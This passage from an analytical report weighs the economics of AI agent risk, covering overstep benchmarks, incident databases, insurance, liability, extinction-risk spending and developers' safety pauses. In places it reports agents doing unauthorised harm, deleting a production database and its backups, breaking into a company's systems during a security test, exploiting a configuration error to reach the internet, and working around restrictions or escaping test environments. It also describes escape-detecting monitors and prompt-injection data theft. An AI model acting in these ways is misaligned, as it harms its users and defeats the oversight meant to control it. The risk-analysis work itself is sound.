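Other tests show how much the rate depends on the design. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), agents had to work out from company policy whether they were allowed to act. When they were not allowed to act, they did harm before gathering enough evidence in 32.8% of runs. For OpenAI's Astra and Sol models, the figures were 7.2% and 9.7%, largely because these models usually read the policy first. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on requests the user had not authorised. When a request appeared to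 come from someone in the user's family or household, agents acted on it 40.3% of the time.

Converting any of these rates into a risk of ruin also requires knowing the share of oversteps that are ruinous. Suppose a firm's agents do 10,000 tasks a year and overstep in 19.2% of them. The annual chance of ruin would be 0.5% if about 1 overstep in 380,000 were ruinous. Nobody has measured that share. It surely varies with what the agents can access, so an agent that oversteps constantly inside a sealed sandbox may be safer than one that oversteps once a year with the company's master password.

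### What databases and surveys leave out

Public incident databases record real losses, but only from failures that somebody reported. They also don't record how many firms or agent-years those failures came from, so they can't give a failure rate. Ten ruined firms out of 10,000 would be a rate of 0.1%, while ten out of 100,000 would be 0.01%. If only a tenth of such failures became public, the true rates would be ten times as high, so a count of ten could mean a rate anywhere from 0.01% to 1%.

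Companies have good reasons to keep failures quiet, since publicity can worry customers and attract lawsuits. Small losses that a firm repairs the same day are even less likely to reach a database. But a dramatic story can spread before anyone has checked it, as the Swedish case did. Databases may therefore miss many incidents and exaggerate the ones they include.

Incident databases can describe recovered losses as if they were permanent. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page describes "significant data loss" at Lemkin's company, although he recovered the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, uses the same phrase for PocketOS, whose data was also recovered. A researcher who estimated the size of losses from such summaries would overestimate both.

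Missing reports can also distort comparisons between systems. *Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI* examined 203 finance incidents from the AI Incident Database. It found that failures of highly automated systems were 5.76 times as likely to cause harm as failures of systems under human supervision (95% interval 1.53 to 8.37). But the study classified incidents by keywords, and its sample contains only reported ones. For example, two kinds of system might each have 100 failures, 20 of them harmful, with all the harmful ones reported. If 40 of the supervised systems' harmless failures were also reported but only five of the automated systems', the harm rates would appear to be 33% and 80%. Failures of the automated systems would then look 2.4 times as likely to cause harm, even though the true rate is 20% for both.

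The study reports that its result holds up under several checks for such bias. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is much less certain. Srivastava and Sah say a convincing test would need more than 500 incidents, experts to judge how automated each system was, and the number of deployments behind those incidents. It would also need records of near misses, which aviation collects through confidential reporting but most users of AI do not.

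A survey of companies could estimate how often failures happen, because it includes firms that had no incident. But respondents may not know about a failure or may not want to admit it, and they may disagree about what counts as one. Surveys are even worse at measuring ruin, because failed firms do not answer them. If 1,000 firms ran their agents unattended for a year and 20 failed, a survey at the end of the year could reach only the 980 survivors. The rule of three would then put the annual risk at no more than about 0.3%, although 2% of the firms had failed. Researchers can avoid this by listing the firms at the start of the year and finding out what happened to each.

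For now, a firm has to choose its restrictions using a risk estimate that could be off by a factor of ten or more in either direction. An error of that size changes the best choice in the earlier example. The table shows the recalculated value of the business for owners who could earn 4% elsewhere, with all three risks scaled up or down together.

| Annual chance of failure | Full approval | Screening | Unattended running |
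|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the assumed rates | $24.9 million | $34.4 million | $37.5 million |
| As assumed | $24.1 million | $29.8 million | $22.7 million |
| Ten times the assumed rates | $17.6 million | $8.9 million | Below zero |

Screening is best only in the middle row. Full approval gives the most stable value if people stop 95% of failures, but Anthropic's test gives reason to doubt that they do. A limit on the size of a failure depends less on these unknown rates. Knight could not have known the chance that an update would miss one server, but it could have made its $2 million limit stop the trading.

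## Does the organisation pay for the losses it risks?

The firm in the example has $10 million of capital, so it cannot pay for all of a $12 million failure. Under limited liability, owners do not have to cover a company's debts from their own money, so customers, suppliers or anyone else with a claim would bear the other $2 million. If the failure cost $100 million, the owners would still lose only their $10 million and the $30 million of future business, and other people would bear $90 million.

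| Setting | Annual result for the owners | For everyone, failure costs $12 million | For everyone, failure costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | $0.96 million | $0.958 million | $0.87 million |
| Automatic screening | $1.20 million | $1.19 million | $0.75 million |
| Unattended running | $0.80 million | $0.76 million | −$1.00 million |

The owners choose screening however much a failure costs other people. For a $100 million failure, full approval would be better for everyone taken together if approvers really stop 95% of failures. Compared with approval, screening earns the owners an extra $240,000 a year and costs other people an extra $360,000.

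### Owners who cannot pay

A person or firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 of assets treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm as if it did $30,000. Such people take up activities that cost society more than they are worth, and they spend too little on safety.

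Suppose a firm's annual chance of a $100 million failure is 0.2% divided by its yearly safety spending in millions of dollars, so that spending $100,000 leaves a 2% chance. Spending $447,000 minimises the total of safety costs and expected harm, and leaves a 0.45% chance. Owners who can lose only $10 million would spend $141,000 and accept a 1.4% chance. Because they bear a tenth of the harm, they would spend about a third as much on safety and have about three times as many failures.

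That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law required $447,000 of safety spending, any firm with at least $25 million of assets would comply, whereas under strict liability a firm with $25 million would spend only $224,000. But a firm with $10 million would still find it cheaper to ignore the standard. Courts would also have to work out how much care an agent requires.

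Shavell considers several remedies, but all of them have gaps. If the law requires a firm to insure against all the harm it could do, the firm pays for its expected harm through the premium. This works well when the insurer can see how careful the firm is and charges accordingly. Otherwise the firm may take even less care than an uninsured one, because it no longer has its own assets at stake. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that requiring a minimum level of assets may be better in that case. An insurer could verify a spending cap or a sandbox fairly easily, but it would struggle to tell whether reviewers read what they approve.

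A minimum asset rule also shuts out firms whose activities are worthwhile. With screening, the example firm earns $1.4 million a year and causes $0.5 million in expected harm if a failure costs $100 million. It could pay for that expected harm, but a rule requiring $100 million of capital would stop it from running agents.

Regulators can instead order a precaution, such as a sandbox for any agent that handles customer records. How well the rule works depends on the regulator's knowledge, and it does not make firms pay for harm the precaution fails to prevent. Courts can also make shareholders or a parent company pay, which helps if those owners have money and can control what the firm does. Criminal penalties can deter people who have little money to lose, but imposing them is costly for society.

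### What insurers will cover

Insurers have responded to AI agents both by excluding AI from existing policies and by selling new ones. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly public material from insurers and regulators. It finds a public position for 461 of the 1,430 combinations. In 52.7% of these, the insurer claimed to cover the threat, and in 19.7% it excluded the threat. The remaining 27.5% were "silent", meaning that the policy neither explicitly covered the threat nor excluded it. The 52.7% is an upper limit, because the paper often relies on marketing pages, and a contract may cover less.

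Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add three standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A lawyer interviewed for the article had seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. But an agent that deletes a client's database does mainly financial damage, so the wording of a firm's cyber or professional liability policy may matter more. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much wider AI exclusion that applies to professional errors and directors' liability.

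*Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports the opposing view of John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh. Doyle noted "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad exclusions would cause confusion. Brokers earn money by arranging cover, but his worry is reasonable, since AI may be only one of several causes of a loss.

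Several insurers now sell cover written specifically for AI.

| Policy | Launched | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | 2018 | Backs a seller's guarantee that its AI will perform as promised |
| Armilla | April 2025 | Liability cover, with a limit raised to $25 million in January 2026 |
| AIUC | July 2025 | Cover of up to $50 million for agents, tied to an audit |
| HSB | March 2026 | Liability cover for small businesses |
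| Cowbell | November 2026 | Separate agent liability cover for small and medium-sized firms |

Cowbell's standalone AI agent policy is for losses that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Other insurers, including CFC, are adding AI cover to the policies they already sell (Insurance Business, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, notes that such extensions often come with lower limits or extra conditions.

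*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover, meaning older policies that neither mention nor exclude agents, and that insurers have charged nothing for it. The paper's lead author works for AIUC, which would benefit if firms bought separate policies for agents.

Few prices are public, and insurers have little experience to base them on. Leung and colleagues found no published record of how claims had developed for any of the new policies. A companion study compared the available cover with 3,054 public incidents. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent problem.

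Insurers also do not yet seem to charge for one of the most dangerous ways to set up an agent. An agent that can read private data, take in material from strangers and send messages out is open to data theft through instructions hidden in that material. Leung and colleagues advise removing one of these three abilities before looking for insurance, which can at best supplement this limit on the agent's autonomy.

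### How insurance changes the firm's choice

If the firm could fully insure against its $12 million failure at a premium equal to the expected claims, it would pay $12,000 a year with full approval, $60,000 with screening and $240,000 with unattended running. A failure would no longer end the business, so the firm could again choose by expected value, which would be highest for unattended running, by $20,000 a year.

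Real insurers also charge for their costs and their own risk. If they added more than about 11% to expected claims, screening would again be best. But if an insurer charged the same premium for all three settings, unattended running would be the best setting by $200,000 a year. The insurer therefore has to know which setting the firm uses and check that the firm doesn't loosen it later.

Insurance that covers only part of a very large loss is worth little to a firm's owners. After a $100 million loss, a firm with a $50 million policy and $10 million of capital would still be $40 million short. It would fail anyway, so the owners would have paid premiums only for other people's benefit. Shavell makes the same point about the person with $30,000 of assets, who would spend 70% of the premium for a $100,000 policy on covering losses they would never have borne. A government that wants victims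 to be compensated may therefore have to make insurance compulsory.

### Why shared failures cannot be pooled

Insurance works by pooling many separate risks. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with an independent 0.5% annual chance of a $12 million failure. It can expect 50 failures and $600 million of claims a year, and will almost never see more than 75 failures. Adding customers makes the average claim per firm more predictable.

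If all 10,000 firms use the same AI model, and the 0.5% is the chance of a fault that hits them all, expected claims are still $600 million a year. But in most years there are no claims, and about once in 200 years the insurer owes $120 billion, which is 200 years of premiums. Adding customers only makes that bill larger, as with the faulty update described earlier.

Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so one faulty model could cause losses for many customers at once. Hurricanes also hit many customers at once, but insurers can limit how many houses they cover on one coast and can measure wind speed. Leung and colleagues argue that a faulty model has no such external trigger and no obvious scale of severity. They found no public product that covers the combined losses across insurers' customers.

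They list six partial remedies, in the order in which they expect them to develop:

1. AI companies promise to cover some of their customers' legal claims, such as copyright claims.
2. Firms keep a second model supplier.
3. Similar firms form a mutual insurer, which pays ordinary claims itself and buys protection against larger ones.
4. Insurers share their largest losses in a common pool.
5. Investors buy catastrophe bonds, on which they lose money if a specified disaster occurs.
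6. The government pays for losses above a set amount.

If half of the 10,000 firms used a different model with unrelated faults, the worst loss from one fault would fall to $60 billion. But a firm gains little from a second supplier unless it can switch quickly. Catastrophe bonds need a measurable trigger, and the length of an outage may be a poor measure of the damage it did. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers exclude losses from failures at model suppliers. A firm's AI insurance could therefore exclude the failure most likely to hit all its competitors at the same time.

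### The government as insurer of last resort

Private insurers could probably cover a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses a figure of about $20 billion and examines whether leading AI companies could pay that much themselves.

For larger losses, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme. Any company that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover catastrophic losses. The fee would depend on the risk. For a model with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million.

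A survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. Each expert would give an estimate and predict how the others would answer. The scheme would pay more for answers that were more common than the experts had predicted. If 30% of experts gave an answer that the group had expected from only 20%, those who gave it would earn a bonus. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they believe that enough of the others will. The government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee, which would remove the developer's incentive to play down the danger.

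The fees would help pay for safety research, and projects with many contributors would receive more public money. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four companies gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million in total, but if one company gave $4 million, the project would receive no top-up.

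Nuclear power provides the main precedent. In the United States, private insurance pays roughly the first $500 million of an accident's cost, an industry pool pays up to about $16 billion, and the government backs the rest. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout argues that clear liability and compulsory insurance also gave insurers a reason to study risks and promote safer designs. But the government priced its own coverage crudely, multiplying each plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so an operator could not lower its fee by training its staff better.

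*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects that state-backed compensation can leave profits with companies while taxpayers bear the losses, which encourages risk-taking. Trout replies that taxpayers are exposed already, because no government can credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster. On that view, it is better to charge companies in advance for that help than to provide it free.

The greater weakness is the probability estimate, because even a survey that rewards honesty cannot supply knowledge that the experts lack. If they put the chance in the example at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the fee would rise from $100 million to $1 billion, and nobody could use a claims record to check which estimate was right. A government also could not compensate anybody for human extinction, as Trout accepts, so the fee for that risk would be a tax meant to discourage dangerous activity.

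### How much to spend against extinction

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million per life that American policymakers use to value safety measures. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, this comes to about 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

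A company bears little of this risk. At the same value per life, a 1% chance of killing all 340 million Americans is an expected loss of $34 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion that took the risk would count an expected loss of only $10 billion. Its managers would also die, which gives them a reason to be careful that doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

How much a society should spend depends on what the spending achieves. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified, even with no weight on future generations. In the investor newsletter *preventing the terminator scenario*, Klement quotes some of the individual results, which range from 5.9% of GDP a year, if the spending reduces the risk by only a fifth, to 29.5%, if future generations count.

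### How much risk to accept for growth

An earlier model by Jones asks how long a society should keep using an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption by a fraction *g* and carries a probability δ of extinction. If a year of life is worth *v* years of consumption, the society should continue as long as

δ*v* < *g*.

Jones's main example sets *g* at 10%, δ at 1% and *v* at 6, so the annual loss is worth 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive, so *v* rises. With logarithmic utility, *v* reaches 10 after 40 years, when the loss equals the gain and people stop taking the risk. By then consumption is 55 times as high, but the chance that humanity has died out is 33%. If the value of extra consumption falls faster (a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), people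 stop after four and a half years, with a 4.4% chance of extinction.

The answer is extremely sensitive to δ. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, the loss would be worth 12% of consumption, and even the bolder society should never start. Medical progress raises the acceptable risk. Counting only expected years of life, a person with 40 years left could accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death in return for 80 years if they survive. *The AI Dilemma*, an outside summary and extension of the model, adds the option to pause for safety research and allows for growth without AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because society loses less by waiting and can use the time to make the technology safer.

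### When the expected loss has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can break down for catastrophes. His "dismal theorem" concerns the value of saving a dollar now for a future that might be disastrous. Suppose a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. If the probabilities of these outcomes are 1% and 0.1%, they add 1 and 10 to the expected value of the dollar. A fall to a thousandth, with a probability of 0.01%, adds 100. If this pattern continues, the total is infinite, and by this reasoning society should give up almost everything today to protect itself.

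Lundberg's bound on ruin fails for a similar reason when losses have heavy tails. Weitzman showed that limited data alone can produce heavy tails. A society with limited data cannot be sure how variable its future is, so it has to give extreme outcomes more weight than a normal distribution would.

The infinity depends on assuming that harm has no upper limit as consumption approaches zero. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, which is finite, so removing a one-in-a-million risk to all of them would justify spending $3.4 billion. With such a cap the calculation gives a finite answer, but that answer depends on the cap and on the probability of events that nobody has observed. Without a cap, the theorem cannot be used to rank policies that all leave some risk of disaster, just as an infinite penalty for ruin could not be used to rank the firm's three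 settings.

### Several catastrophes at once

AI also competes for money with other dangers. Martin and Pindyck's earlier result, that projects can each pass a test and still cost too much together, follows from a simple rule. If preventing a catastrophe is worth a share *w* of consumption and costs a share τ, a society with a relative risk aversion of 2 should choose the set of projects with the highest

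(1 + the sum of *w*/(1 − *w*)) × (the product of all the (1 − τ)).

Suppose an AI safety programme is worth 30% of consumption and costs 27%, while a pandemic programme is worth 20% and costs 5%. The score is 1.04 for the AI programme alone, 1.19 for the pandemic programme alone and 1.16 for both. The AI programme would be worth funding on its own, but the society should fund only the pandemic programme, which has the highest score. With the pandemic programme funded, preventing the AI catastrophe is worth 25.5% of remaining consumption, less than the 27% it costs.

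The effect is small for cheaper programmes. If two programmes are each worth 5%, the second is still worth 4.8% after the first. Judging AI safety separately is therefore a modest error at 1% of GDP but a serious one at 25%. The rule applies only to catastrophes that reduce consumption. If two catastrophes could each cause extinction, preventing one would make preventing the other more worthwhile, because humanity would be more likely to survive to benefit.

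### Decisions that rest on guesses

All these calculations need a probability of extinction, which nobody can measure. An article on the Indian news site DT Next describes some of Jones's inputs as "guesstimates" and quotes his admission that the question first seemed "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics". A precise answer such as 5.9% of GDP can hide how rough the inputs are.

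A break-even calculation requires fewer guesses. If GDP is $90,000 per person, spending 1% of GDP every year for ten years costs $9,000 per person. At $10 million per life, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.09 percentage points. People who disagree about whether the total risk is 1% or 20% might still agree that such a reduction is possible, but they would need evidence that the money could achieve it.

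A government can make this calculation without counting the lives of people not yet born. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on catastrophic risks than governments now spend. Counting all future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which they think a democratic government cannot impose.

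## How do organisations set limits in practice?

Regulators in some older industries state how much risk of disaster they will accept, often as a probability per year or per hour. AI developers have mostly set their limits in words. Their decisions, such as delaying a release or leaving a training run idle, show more clearly how much they will give up for safety.

### Limits in insurance, aviation and workplace safety

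| Field | Who sets the limit | Limit | Main data behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers in the EU | EU law, enforced by national supervisors | A 0.5% chance per year that losses exceed the required capital | Decades of claims and market prices |
| Large passenger aircraft | Aviation regulators in the US and EU | About 1 in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition | Accident records and failure rates of parts |
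| Workplaces in Britain | Parliament, the courts and the safety regulator | Risk as low as reasonably practicable, with upper limits on the chance of death | Injury records and an agreed value for preventing a death |

The EU's Solvency II directive, which has applied to insurers since 2016, requires enough capital to cover the 99.5% value at risk over one year. Its stated aim is that "ruin occurs no more often than once in every 200 cases". An insurer that stayed exactly at this standard for ten years would have a 4.9% chance of ruin. Insurers calculate the requirement with a standard formula, which includes shocks such as a 39% fall in listed shares, or with their own model if the supervisor approves it. An insurer whose capital drops below the requirement has two months to submit a recovery plan, so it has to act while it can still pay its customers. If its capital drops below a lower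 minimum and it cannot recover quickly, it loses its licence.

No insurer has 200 years of comparable records, so the 0.5% is an extrapolation. But they do have claims from millions of policies, and houses burn down for much the same reasons every year. Xu and colleagues noted that insurers of AI agents have no closed claims to work from. An agent's behaviour can also change with each new model.

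For large aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency set a target of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour for the average probability of each failure condition that could cause a catastrophe, such as the loss of the plane. They also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

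The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident records. Historically there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, which leaves a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each.

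By the rule of three, confirming such a low rate by flying would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of parts such as pumps and sensors, and check that backups do not fail for the same reason. They cannot estimate how many errors remain in software, so the regulators require stricter development and testing for critical software instead.

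Aviation offers no method for showing that software, including an AI model, meets a numerical target. Its rule that no single failure may be catastrophic is easier to copy. At PocketOS, one command deleted both the live database and its backups, and a firm can make that impossible without knowing any probabilities.

Aviation's figures also depend on assumptions about people. Boeing rated a fault in the 737 MAX's flight-control software as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would respond correctly. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. A firm that counts on approvers to stop 95% of failures makes a similar assumption.

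### Britain's test of gross disproportion

British law sets a duty instead of a single numerical limit on risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators describe as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 court case about a miner killed when an unsupported underground road collapsed. An employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so employers must still take precautions that cost slightly more than their benefit.

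The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator, added numerical limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It suggested a maximum annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and it regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. HSE has no fixed definition of "gross" disproportion between cost and benefit, but its guidance cites ratios from an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, a ratio of 3 means that an employer must spend up to £6 million for each death it can expect to prevent.

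In the example of a firm with three settings for its agents, moving from screening to full approval costs $400,000 a year. If a failure costs $42 million, including lost future business, the move prevents $168,000 of expected losses a year. The cost is 2.4 times the benefit, so full approval fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the same ratio of 3 would require it. The British duty protects people's health and safety, so it would not apply to the owners' money. A similar ratio could make sense for losses the firm would impose on others.

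ALARP also requires an estimate of how much each precaution reduces the risk. Employers can draw on decades of injury reports to make this estimate for a machine guard, but the best public evidence for an approval step is a single Anthropic experiment with planted commands.

### How AI developers word their limits

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" level, this standard also applies during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The standard leaves these people to judge how small the risks must be.

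OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. HSE treats the risk of an industrial accident that kills at least 50 people as intolerable if its annual chance is above 1 in 5,000. OpenAI's definition specifies the size of the harm but not an acceptable probability.

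OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI wants this to develop into a full safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. It concedes that such a case would be hard to make as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) also borrows from those two industries, and recommends doing the risk management work before the final training run to reduce the burden.

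### What OpenAI gave up

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems Saachi Jain said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI therefore gave up an earlier launch and some of the autonomy that customers might have paid for. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

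OpenAI also paused training twice. In July, agents in one of its security tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI then stopped some frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026) adds that one class of computing allocation fell by 59%. The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI described this pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises. OpenAI acknowledged there that its stronger evidence requirements slow releases, but said they give it more confidence to proceed.

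The closest thing to a published price is the roughly 20% that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds to its computing use, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). By Leike's method, that is a 20% performance tax on whatever work the company monitors. OpenAI has also described its pauses as having a competitive cost, without giving an amount, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In August, Anthropic saw no need to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that this could put the two companies on different release schedules while both prepared to go public.

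Limits on AI autonomy can also disrupt customers' work. Before it released the first Astra model, OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. It expected more disruption at launch than it ultimately wants, but did not estimate how often it would happen. OpenAI did give figures for the safety gain. In tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

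Some controls cost little until someone uses them. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job, and output from its most capable research models also stops if the control system becomes unavailable. Knight Capital lost $460 million, and at its average rate of loss, 35 seconds would have cost about $6 million. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or system gives the instruction, and Knight's staff took far longer than that to understand what was happening.

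### Anthropic's and Microsoft's choices

In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It explained in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, so it was responding more to what might have happened than to the damage done. The suspension presumably makes its tests less realistic, since customers' agents use the live internet.

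Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a narrower control than cutting off the internet. A classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Only the tasks it stops are lost, whereas cutting off the internet affects every evaluation that needs it.

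Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), an article in THE Journal, reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, so a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. It had not yet used the draft in training, so it had not yet given anything up to follow the code.

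The tests by Davidovich and colleagues give a rough upper limit on how much such a rule could reduce the share of tasks a model solves. Suppose that whenever the security rules broke a task's standard solution, every agent that still succeeded did so by working around the rules. A model that obeyed Microsoft's code would then have solved 43.8% of the possible tasks, instead of 65.1%. The real drop would be smaller, because many of the agents' other methods were probably legitimate.

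None of the three companies appears to have put a money figure on these decisions, but an outsider who knew the cost and the reduction in risk could work out the implied price. For example, if a developer spends $200 million a year on extra monitoring that lowers the annual chance of a serious incident by two percentage points, it is acting as if preventing a serious incident is worth at least $10 billion. That price would reflect the company's own exposure as well as harm to others. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments.

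### One procedure from the four methods

Many firms that use agents have no formal way to set limits. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) reports a LinkedIn poll of finance professionals in which 88% reported no working governance framework for agents. People chose whether to answer, so the poll may not represent the industry. But in regulatory filings, too, only 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal governance policy.

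A firm could combine the four methods in this order:

1. **Cap the ruin probability.** The firm decides what loss would ruin it, and the highest chance of ruin it will accept over a stated period. It rules out any setting that exceeds this cap.
2. **Limit what one failure can destroy.** If the firm can divide an exposure, such as the balance of a payment account, it keeps the exposure to half the Kelly fraction or less. If it cannot, as with full control of a database, it uses a sandbox to separate the valuable parts or removes the agent's access.
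3. **Charge for the worst losses.** Each use of agents pays a charge on its expected shortfall, and the firm chooses the setting that earns most after the charge.
4. **Set review thresholds.** For the actions that remain, the firm compares the cost of a review with the harm it would probably prevent.

The cap comes first because later gains cannot make up for ruin. The firm has to check the cap again after the second step because, if failures are now smaller, the cap may allow a setting it had ruled out.

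### The example with a 5% cap

Suppose the firm with $10 million of capital accepts a 5% chance of ruin from its agents over ten years. The annual chance of ruin then has to stay below about 0.51%. This is almost the same as the European insurance standard, although that standard covers all of an insurer's risks. Full approval meets the limit easily, screening only just meets it, and unattended running exceeds it.

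Under the Kelly rule, the firm would use none of the three settings as they stand. If it could scale down the work and the possible loss together, it could do about 40% of the work with screening at half Kelly, and would give up about $850,000 a year. If the danger comes from one shared database, doing less work may not make a failure any smaller. A sandbox that limits each failure to $4 million would let the firm keep all the work. That loss is 40% of the firm's capital, slightly less than a failure would cost at half Kelly.

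It would now take three failures to ruin the firm. If failures are independent and happen at most once a year, unattended agents have a 0.09% chance of causing three in ten years. Running agents unattended in the sandbox therefore stays well within the cap, even if the firm never rebuilds its capital.

With a 4% charge on the 99% expected shortfall, unattended agents in the sandbox earn $1.36 million a year, before the cost of the sandbox. Screening earns $1.30 million in the same sandbox and $1.10 million without one.

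Finally, suppose that only 1,000 actions a year could cause the $4 million failure, and that an engineer can review each one for $80 and catch 89% of the harmful ones. The reviews cost $80,000 a year and prevent about $71,000 of expected losses, so they fail the simple review threshold. But they reduce the expected shortfall from $4 million to $0.88 million, which saves about $125,000 in capital charges. Including that saving, the reviews are worthwhile if the engineer catches at least 60% of harmful actions. At 89%, they raise the firm's annual result to $1.48 million.

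If the sandbox costs less than about $380,000 a year, the firm should therefore run its agents there unattended, except for the 1,000 reviewed actions. Otherwise it should use screening.

### What happens if the failure rates double?

| Option | Ruin within ten years, as assumed | Ruin within ten years, rates doubled | Annual result, as assumed | Annual result, rates doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
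| Full approval | 1.0% | 2.0% | $0.94 million | $0.88 million |
| Automatic screening | 4.9% | 9.6% | $1.10 million | $0.80 million |
| Unattended running | 18.3% | 33.5% | $0.88 million | $0.64 million |
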